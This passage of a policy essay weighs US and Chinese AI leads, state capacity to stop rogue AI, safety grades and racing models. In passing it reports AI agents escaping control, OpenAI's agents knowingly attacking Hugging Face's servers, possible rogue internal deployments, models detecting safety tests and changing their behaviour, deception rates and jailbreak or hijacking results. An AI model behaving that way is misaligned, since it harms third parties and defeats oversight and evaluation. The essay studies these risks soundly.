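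He illustrates the idea with the equation *Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*, in which *Y₀* is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* determines how strongly growth accelerates. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of the world's output and the rest of the world has 40 percent. If *k* is 0.001 a year, they initially grow at 6 and 4 percent a year.

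| Year | Leading country's output | Everyone else's output | Leading country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both had grown at the same steady rate, the leading country's share would have stayed at 60 percent. Instead, it rises by nine points in the first ten years and by 29 points in the next six and a half. The equation makes the country's output infinite after 16 years and eight months, so in reality some physical limit would slow its growth before then.

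The leading country needs more than half of the world's output for this to work. If it had a quarter, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter now, and Davidson thinks AI could plausibly take it past half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. China has about 17 percent, so its output would have to grow roughly fivefold relative to everyone else's to reach half. A group of allies could also do this together, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

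Davidson's main reason for doubt is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is easier than inventing it, which is partly why Japan and China once grew so much faster than the United States. Selling AI abroad would also spread its benefits. For example, an American AI company might earn a fortune by teaching German workers to build better robots in German factories, but Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making some of their most profitable sales.

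The CCP could give such an order more easily than Washington could. But Di Dongsheng's plan for spreading Chinese AI abroad would instead make other countries dependent on China while helping them grow.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead might never be overtaken. Davidson leaves open whether other countries would allow this.

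Wealth alone would not make nuclear powers obey. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but little power to make it do anything it strongly opposes. However, a country whose economy had outgrown all others could afford satellites and interceptors on the scale Pimpale describes, even if they remained expensive. Economic growth could therefore lead to the same military dominance without the leading country having threatened anyone along the way.

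### Lead in what?

When people warn that China might take the lead in AI, Bauschard asks, "Lead in what?" He lists a dozen possible answers, including benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing, energy and the ability to put AI to use in institutions. A different country could lead in each. An American model might solve the hardest mathematics problem while a Chinese one ran in more factories, cars and hospitals. He also asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, overcomes the other side's countermeasures and lasts beyond the next model release.

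The United States leads in models and chips, and Bauschard cites estimates that it has more than ten times as many data centres as China. China is ahead in much of what a country needs to turn designs into machines. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and The Stanford Review's *How China's Energy Supremacy Threatens U.S. AI Dominance* says its energy lead is growing. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000. The Wire China's *Why Washington Needs a Robotics Strategy* (2026) argues that this advantage compounds, because working robots produce data that can improve the next ones.

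UTS (2026), an Australian university, attributes China's strength in humanoid robots to dense networks of parts suppliers, many of which already make motors and electronics for electric cars. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China also has a "chokehold" on critical raw materials and on components such as magnets and batteries, and could use it to disrupt American plans for AI.

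Factories matter in war because numbers can beat quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* reports on a recent RAND study of AI and warfare, which found that 950 cheap drones would defeat a smaller number of better ones. The calculation uses a model from the First World War. In the model's best-known form, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. By that rule, 950 cheap drones would narrowly beat 300 drones that were each ten times as good. Real battles are messier, and a superintelligence might coordinate the smaller force much better, but because the number of units is squared, a lack of numbers is very hard to make up for.

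A lead in AI models is therefore worth more to a country that can quickly build what the models design. The same six-month lead would probably be more dangerous if China held it than if America did, and China's factories give it some protection against an American lead. The leads that Bauschard treats as separate might not stay separate, though. If an American lead in models lasted long enough, it could become a lead in manufacturing, because a superintelligence could design automated factories and find substitutes for Chinese magnets.

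### How long a lead would have to last

Winter-Levy compares how fast a state turns AI progress into military advantage with how fast its rivals adapt. Better software can give a state an advantage quickly and secretly. If AI suddenly improved at interpreting the satellite images and intercepted signals a state already collected, the state's rivals might not know that their missile trucks had become easier to find. New hardware takes longer and is harder to hide. The United States, for example, will launch the first of a planned group of radar satellites in 2028, and other countries will be able to watch the later launches.

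A lead of around six months, like the present one, would be too short to build a global surveillance system or missile shield unless AI also made construction enormously faster. In Davidson's example, a company owns $1 trillion of machines, the rest of the world has $400 trillion, and competitors will catch up in nine months. If the company's machines could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion by then ($1 trillion × 2⁹). But Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI arrived, so the company would need nearly nine years to overtake the rest of the world. He now finds faster doubling more plausible, because AI might first improve its own software a great deal.

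Leads also shrink because rivals copy, through theft, distillation or downloading published weights. Even an announcement can help rivals catch up. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to think. Davidson thinks this made similar models much easier to build, and DeepSeek released one four months later.

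A government that wanted to dominate the world could keep its best AI secret. That would end distillation and open release, although the companies would lose their customers. Theft might also become harder. A reader of the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that once AI did all the research, no human would know the secrets, so foreign agencies would have nobody to recruit. The reader thinks even a small country could then outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe"), provided nobody attacked it or cut off most of its trade.

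Other countries would have strong reasons to do that, if they noticed in time. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China would have time to notice an American breakthrough. But it adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, so a breakthrough might surprise them.

If a Chinese laboratory took the lead and published its model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Americans would soon have the same model. To build a decisive lead, the CCP would first have to stop its laboratories from publishing their best work. Other governments could treat a sudden end to Chinese releases as a warning, though companies might also stop publishing for commercial reasons.

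### Several AI-armed autocracies

If leads stay short and nuclear deterrence holds, several powers may have superintelligence without any being able to conquer the others. The autocratic blocs that Amodei fears could still form, because people would have no comparable AI to defend themselves against their own governments. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superstates are too evenly matched to defeat one another, and each uses the endless war between them to control its own population.

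This outcome could happen even if Kang and colleagues are entirely right about China's foreign policy, because it would not require any government to want foreign territory. Some of the obstacles to world conquest would make it more likely, because copying would spread the tools of repression to more governments and nuclear weapons would discourage anyone from intervening. According to the V-Dem Institute, 72 percent of the world's people already lived in autocracies in 2024.

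The whole world could resemble Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* only if the democracies became autocracies too. If some democracies survived, people living in autocracies might still learn that others lived better, as East Germans did from West German television. AI could make such broadcasts much easier to block. But a government that blocked them would still have to compete with freer countries, and might fall behind if those countries made better use of their people's ideas. That pressure would weaken if AI, rather than people, produced most of the ideas.

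Most autocracies could not build a superintelligence themselves and would have to get one from a larger power. A dictator who relied on Chinese AI to run his police would have reason to fear that Beijing could switch it off or had trained it to obey Beijing over him. By supplying the AI, perhaps at the dictator's own request, China could gain a great deal of control over such a country without invading it.

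## Which states are more likely to lose control of AI

A government could use a superintelligence to dominate other countries only while it kept control of the system. Many Western writers assume that China would be more likely than the United States to lose control, because Chinese laboratories publish little safety work and Chinese officials have reason to hide bad news. Others expect the opposite, because a ruling party that tolerates no rivals might be the first to see AI as a potential rival.

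### A party that wants brakes

In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the Party would be cautious about AI. He drew on a speech that Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven men on the Party's top committee, gave in Davos that January. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises the speech as a warning against unrestrained competition in AI. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China could not go all out on AI "without knowing what the brakes are". Ding also runs the office of the Party's cybersecurity commission, which Shih believes is in charge of AI.

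Shih thinks the Party fears that someone, possibly one of its own members, will use AI to take power from it. He therefore expects it to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with orders to stop the system if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut the system down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

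Patel asked what would prompt a shutdown. Shih's example was AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could stop it. The censors would notice that quickly, whereas a capable system with aims of its own would have good reason to avoid banned topics. Shih is also describing a fear of people misusing AI more than of AI that obeys nobody. The precautions overlap, though, because a team that can shut down DeepSeek's servers can do so for any reason, and a Party that suspects its engineers of plotting will watch their work closely.

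Patel also objected that the Party had shown more enthusiasm for AI than fear of it. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, Chinese technology companies rushed to adopt its models with official encouragement, and Xi told a meeting of business leaders, including Liang Wenfeng, that China had to speed up. Shih replied that the Party wants both AI and a way to slow or stop it.

A LessWrong post in June 2026 took Shih's argument further, with the argument that a government like China's would see Amodei's "country of geniuses" much as it would see an invading army. On this view, the more obsessed with power one thinks the Party is, the more one can trust it to stop a disobedient AI. The post also argued that China already accepts slower progress in AI for the sake of other goals. The country turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States allowed their sale, and it has publicised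 court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI.

Neither example has much to do with safety. Beijing refused the chips in order to help its own chipmakers, and it could reverse both policies if it thought its security depended on faster AI. The author also underrates the American government by expecting it to act only after a public outcry. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, citing national security.

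The author also had doubts, and ended up ambivalent about which country should win. Among other things, the author doubted whether a Chinese official who noticed a problem would report it, given the pressure to win and the danger of looking like a troublemaker.

### Whether bad news reaches the top

The power to shut down an AI system is useful only if the person who holds it knows when to use it and whether it will work. At Chernobyl in April 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button and the reactor's power surged, because the tips of the control rods briefly sped up the reaction as they went in. Tests at a plant in Lithuania had revealed this flaw in 1983, but the designers neither fixed it nor made sure the operators at Chernobyl understood it. An official with the power to shut down DeepSeek could be in the same position if its engineers had concealed a flaw.

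In Wuhan, the problem was delay. On December 30, 2019, the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat group about patients with a SARS-like illness. On January 3 the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. The city reported no new cases for much of the next two weeks, while local and provincial political meetings were under way. The government confirmed only on January 20 that the virus was spreading between people. Three days later it sealed off the city of 11 million, which few democracies could have done so fast.

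Shih's argument fits what Beijing did after January 20, and his critics' argument fits what it did in the three weeks before. The Party would probably stop an AI system quickly and ruthlessly once its leaders knew the system was disobeying them. But they might find out late, and an AI copying itself to other computers could spread faster than a virus.

Companies in democracies suppress bad news too. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, even though its written whistleblowing policy is reasonable. But American engineers can take a warning outside the company, while Chinese engineers depend on their superiors being willing to listen. The reviewers found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, one of the more open Chinese laboratories.

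China tests its AI models, but the way it publishes the results puts little pressure on developers. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, has found serious risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that CAICT reports most of its results anonymously. The government may know which companies did badly, but customers, independent researchers and foreign governments do not. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025) found that later updates covered less. In February 2026 CAICT widened its tests again to include deception and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

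China also has the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American institutes that test AI. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself.

American companies have let outsiders look much more closely at their models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a METR study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No Chinese company took part. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge.

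The best-known cases of AI agents escaping control, at OpenAI and the British government's AISI, come from the countries that disclose the most. These countries also have access to the most capable models, which can probably escape more easily. The shortage of similar reports from China is poor evidence that its laboratories have had fewer incidents.

### Refusing harmful requests

The figures people usually quote against Chinese laboratories concern misuse. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's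 safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Anthropic uses these figures to argue for tighter export controls, which would hurt its Chinese competitors.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, ran the test. It also found that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that someone had planted. The US government has an interest in the result. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announcing that "American AI dominates". The choice of tests may be biased, but the bias would have to be very large to explain a gap between 94 and 8 percent.

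Those results are now old, and a newer Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the 31 publicly known agent hijacking methods that CAISI tried worked on the model. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI, without stating a malicious purpose, asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI's criticisms are easier to believe because it published favorable findings alongside them.

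Some Chinese companies have also begun to limit what their models can do. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The figures come from Moonshot's own account of the release, and the model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33 percent. Even so, removing the material makes sense for a company that publishes its weights. Anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing, but restoring missing knowledge takes more work.

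Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of its weights because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai presents the model as a benefit to defenders and claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) is less flattering, reporting that Chinese labs are tuning their models for hacking while some American labs slow their releases. Both accounts can be true, because a company can deliberately build a dangerous capability and still be careful about who gets it first.

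These numbers are very weak evidence of which country is more likely to lose control of AI. A model that writes malware for anyone who asks is dangerous, but it is doing what people tell it. Even if a model refuses every such request, it might still break into another company's servers for reasons of its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Hijacking is a little closer to loss of control because the agent stops obeying its owner, but it then obeys the attacker.

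### Controlling the system itself

The AI Safety Index is one of the few attempts to compare companies on how they control AI. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The index's "existential safety" category covers how companies plan to control systems that match or exceed humans, how they monitor the AI they use internally, and how they support safety research.

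| Company | Country | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

The three companies with the best safety grades are American-owned, which supports the view that the United States is ahead on safety. But an elected government does not seem to be enough to ensure that a country's AI companies are safe. xAI scored lower overall than two of the three Chinese companies, and Mistral, from a democracy in the European Union, came last. If xAI built the first American superintelligence, Anthropic's better grade would matter little.

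Disclosing more also raises a company's grade, since the experts relied mainly on public documents and on a questionnaire that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not return. The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by explaining Chinese regulation to the experts. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the experts praised some practices that Chinese rules encourage or require, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents. But this time they described the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risks.

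Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI. That might make its standards strict, but does not obviously bias it towards either country. The reviewers also criticised the American leaders, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

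Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes international work on AI safety, runs its own comparison of AI models. Its first report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered models from 15 developers around the world in 2025. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models consistently resisted jailbreaks, and most models did poorly on honesty, which Concordia treats as a warning sign for loss of control. Concordia's May 2026 report, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, found that protection against misuse was improving while safety from loss of control had stagnated. The better refusals of models such as GLM-5.2 may therefore give a misleading picture of progress.

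One danger might be specific to China. Its laboratories have to train models to avoid or slant certain political topics, and some people fear that this teaches the models to deceive. An audit of DeepSeek found that politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's reasoning but was missing from its answer. The June LessWrong post looked for evidence of a wider effect and found none. In one recent comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5 deceived in 14.5 percent of cases, while two OpenAI models did so in 47 and 59 percent. The OpenAI models were small open-weight ones, so they are a poor guide to the company's best models, but the result does not support the idea that censorship has made Chinese models unusually deceptive.

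Chinese models can also recognise tests. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, placed models in invented situations that threatened their goals or their continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent for test awareness, and that several Chinese models changed their behaviour when they noticed the test. American models have the same problem, as AISI found with Mythos 5.2.

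### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese officials now regularly mention the risk of losing control of AI. Xi raised it in a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control in relation to AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on September 14 by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development could outpace people's ability to foresee and control it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported the same day that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers.

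The framework is guidance that companies can legally ignore. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous version might foreshadow technical standards and possibly regulations. But while the framework warns about loss of control, it also makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

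It is also unclear what Xi means by the phrase. DigiChina's contributors doubt that China's leaders worry about alignment in the way Yudkowsky and Soares do. CAICT accepts that AI could escape control but gives the risk medium to low priority for now, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory take the risk more seriously. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates their tests of out-of-control risks, which have covered whether models scheme, copy themselves or do AI research without supervision.

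The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after a visit to the Shanghai conference, concludes that regulators still care mainly about political content and that most leading laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance. This is the main weakness in Shih's argument. The Party has a strong motive to keep control of AI, but it has spent decades learning to find forbidden words, which will not help much against a system that has learned to avoid them.

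Some people who spoke to the Asia Society's visitors blamed American chip restrictions for leaving Chinese laboratories too little computing power for safety tests. Chinese companies want those chips for other reasons too, but the complaint is plausible, since a laboratory that is behind will be tempted to use its computing power to catch up. An American company that was behind would face the same temptation. Being behind also has an advantage, because a follower can learn from the leader's accidents. Moonshot had three months to study the attack on Hugging Face before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. If China took the lead and kept its accidents secret, American laboratories could not learn from them.

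## Weighing authoritarian rule against loss of control

A government that knew exactly how likely each country was to lose control of AI would still have to decide how much of that risk to accept to stop an authoritarian rival from winning. The decision depends on how bad each outcome would be. Loss of control might kill everyone, or leave people alive in a world they no longer ran. An authoritarian victory might end self-government in Taiwan, or create a permanent dictatorship over the whole world.

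### Permanent dictatorship and extinction

Philosophers who study threats to humanity's survival often put a permanent world dictatorship in the same category as extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines the category as disasters that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In one of his examples, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to set up a repressive world government. He excludes a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years because humanity could eventually recover from it, even though it would be horrible and some persecuted peoples might not survive.

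Toby Ord uses similar categories in *The Precipice* (2020). Besides extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, he lists unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to an entry on the EA Forum, he divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts the second kind, which rulers enforce on everyone else. A worldwide Chinese dictatorship might begin that way and become one that most people wanted, once nobody remembered anything else.

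Two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. They measure such a disaster by how much it reduces the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose life under the regime is worth nothing, humanity has a 10 percent chance of escaping, and an escape would restore the future it would have had without the regime. The regime would then destroy 90 percent of the future's expected value, while extinction would destroy all of it.

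The ranking also depends on how far ahead one looks. Ord thinks humanity could survive for billions of years, so for him a regime that collapsed after 1,000 years would be a minor loss compared with extinction, provided people recovered afterwards. But someone who lived their whole life under that regime would be no better off than under a permanent one. People who care mainly about those alive now and their children should therefore worry less about permanence and more about how cruel the regime would be.

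A sufficiently cruel dictatorship could be worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* calls a totalitarian regime that lasted for centuries or millennia "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction", though its rough estimate puts the chance of one below 1 percent over the next century. It notes that the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A regime would be worse than extinction only if its subjects' lives were so bad, on average, that it would be better if they had never been born. Most people in China today clearly have lives worth living, so anyone who says CCP rule would be worse than extinction is assuming that it would become far more brutal.

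### Human dictators and AI dictators

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over by itself. He leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad.

He first argues that today's AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, because their developers reward them for it, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. But neither an average person nor an average AI would seize the world. A person who did so would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. An AI that did so would be one its developers had failed to make obedient, but they might still have given it fairly decent values. A human dictator might also want revenge or enjoy hurting people, while an AI with strange aims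 would have little reason to torture anyone.

Davidson raises objections to his own case. A dictator with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating people. Developers also increasingly train AI on automatically scored programming and research tasks, which rewards getting things done more than being kind. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents supports this second objection, since they recognised their attack on Hugging Face as unethical and joined in anyway.

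Readers of the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, raised a more basic problem. One argued that Davidson is right only if it is fairly easy to give AI good values, because otherwise the AI that takes over will probably have aims that have little to do with people. Another mentioned a neural network that was supposed to identify tumours but had learned to identify measuring rulers instead. The researchers could work out what that network was doing, but this reader expects the mistaken aims of more complex systems to be harder to recognise.

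The same reader thought an AI takeover was much more likely to cause extinction than authoritarian rule, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out and most of what people want involves other people, even if they only want others to cower. Someone replied that Hitler needed other Germans to carry out his plans, but a dictator who needed nobody might replace most of humanity with AI companions he liked better. The first reader answered that if any people survived, the world could still improve.

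That answer is the best reason to rank loss of control below most kinds of human dictatorship. Davidson's argument about character also applies less strongly to the CCP than to a lone conspirator. A person who plots to seize the world has shown that he is ruthless, but Xi could gain control of a superintelligence because a Chinese company had built one. He would still have to choose to dominate other countries with it, and after a lifetime in Party politics he might be no less ruthless than Davidson's conspirator.

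### A comfortable world that stops improving

Someone who cared only about people's welfare could concede many points in the CCP's favor and still not want it to run the world. With a superintelligence to plan the economy, the Party might avoid disasters like the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward. It might also relax some everyday controls, though that is doubtful. Most people might then live comfortably. Persecuted minorities would not, but their suffering would barely change the total welfare of trillions of future lives, which is a good reason not to rely on that total alone.

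This world might lack moral progress. Britain ended slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, after campaigners spent decades printing pamphlets and collecting petitions. A government with the values of 1750 and a superintelligence to censor its critics could have kept slavery indefinitely, and free people might still have lived very well. Nobody knows which of today's practices are similar mistakes, but the treatment of farm animals is plausibly one, and the treatment of conscious AI could become another. Under the CCP, people could campaign against such practices only if the Party allowed it. The problem is the form of government rather than Chinese culture, since democratic Taiwan was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage.

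How bad authoritarian rule would be compared with extinction depends on one's moral theory. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian, who wants to maximize happiness, might consider a world a dystopia if it could never get any better, even if everyone in it lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. By that standard, comfortable CCP rule could be nearly as great a loss as extinction. Most people would find it absurd to risk everyone's life to avoid such a comfortable future, and they have a point, because doing so would endanger real people for the sake of a speculative improvement.

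Western countries might not do much better. They also have factory farms, and many of their citizens believe that sinners deserve eternal punishment, which would be a terrible belief to build into a superintelligence. Their political systems might not survive AGI. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one contributor expected the CCP to share the wealth from AI more fairly than American billionaires would. Another replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that elections would give Americans several chances to change course before anything became permanent. The argument about elections is stronger, because elections would help correct mistakes whichever values turned out to be mistaken.

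A permanent dictatorship that prevented moral progress could be almost as bad as extinction, which would also end moral progress. Only cruelty could make the dictatorship worse than extinction. The ranking would be less clear if the AI that escaped control had decent values, as Davidson thinks it might.

### Why fear makes a race more dangerous

A government that fears its rival's victory will accept more risk to prevent it, and its rival may do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster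 with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At 0, the team does not care who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. In the model, all teams feel the same enmity. The paper leaves aside values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

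In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε* faces two effects:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because it matters who wins only if the AI works.
2. If it was going to win anyway, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams, its chance of causing a disaster rises by *ε*.

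The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the enmity halves safety, unless the teams were already at maximum safety. The next table applies the model's formulas to two teams, with *μ* set at an illustrative value of 0.5.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows every capability |
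|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Greater fear does not help either team win. When neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both cut safety by the same amount, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning at every level of enmity. More enmity only raises the chance of disaster, from zero to 75 percent. If the CCP would use superintelligence to impose a terrible dictatorship, Americans would be right to fear its victory, but acting on that fear could still leave everyone in more danger.

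The last column is closest to the position of the United States and China, since each can test the models the other releases. Here the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.25, it would choose a safety level of 0.5 if enmity were 0.5, but only 0.25 if enmity were 1. The enmity in this formula is the follower's, because the leader has to be fast enough that the follower sees no point in cutting corners to overtake it. If the United States is ahead, its laboratories can be more cautious when Beijing is less afraid of an American victory. Scobell and He find that China's leaders fear an American plan to end Communist rule, and by this formula that fear would make leading American laboratories less cautious too.

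Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later analysis, finds that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they learn they are close. A gap of several months could have either effect, depending on how quickly a follower can catch up. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states and considers their enmity, their relative knowledge, and how much performance they must give up for safety.

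The percentages in the table are not forecasts. Nobody has measured *μ* for AI, and real companies can sometimes make a product safer and better at the same time. The model also gives each team only one decision, whereas governments can watch each other and change their minds. The model's main lesson doesn't depend on these details, as long as cutting corners helps a team win and its rival can do the same.

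### A worked example

Suppose a democracy has to choose between racing an authoritarian rival and going slower. The numbers here are invented. If the democracy races, there is a 30 percent chance that someone loses control of AI. If nobody does, the democracy has a 90 percent chance of winning. Going slower cuts the risk of losing control to 10 percent, but the democracy then has only a 60 percent chance of winning if nobody loses control.

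| | Loss of control | Democratic control | Authoritarian control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| Go slower | 10% | 54% | 36% |

Let democratic control be worth 1, loss of control 0, and authoritarian control *a*. In the terms of the racing model, *a* is 1 − *e*, so greater enmity means a lower *a*. The expected value of each choice is:

- Race: 0.63 + 0.07*a*
- Go slower: 0.54 + 0.36*a*

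Racing is better than going slower only if *a*, the value of authoritarian control relative to democratic control, is below 9/29, or about 0.31. This is because racing lowers the chance of authoritarian control by 29 percentage points, but raises the chance of democratic control by 9 points and the chance of loss of control by 20.

China's ambitions affect the answer by changing *a*, the expected value of a Chinese victory. Suppose a Chinese victory would be worth 0 if the CCP imposed a permanent world dictatorship, and 0.8 if it mostly kept to its existing claims. If the chance of a world dictatorship is 20 percent, *a* is 0.64 and the democracy should go slower. If the chance is 80 percent, *a* is 0.16 and it should race. People who agree about the technical risks can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about Xi's intentions.

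However, the technical risk can matter more than his intentions. If racing carried a 40 percent risk of losing control, it would be better only if *a* were below 0, meaning that authoritarian control was worse than losing control. At a 50 percent risk, *a* would have to be below about −0.29. At that risk, even someone who thought a Chinese world dictatorship was as bad as human extinction should prefer to go slower. Racing would also lower the chance of democratic control from 54 to 45 percent.

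A careless rival changes the result in the other direction. The example has so far assumed that going slower limits the risk to 10 percent whoever wins. If the rival instead runs a 30 percent risk whenever it wins, then going slower leaves the democracy facing an 18 percent total risk of losing control and a 28 percent chance of authoritarian control. Racing at the original 30 percent risk is then better if *a* is below about 0.43. It therefore matters whether Chinese laboratories are more careless than American ones, but the evidence on this is poor.

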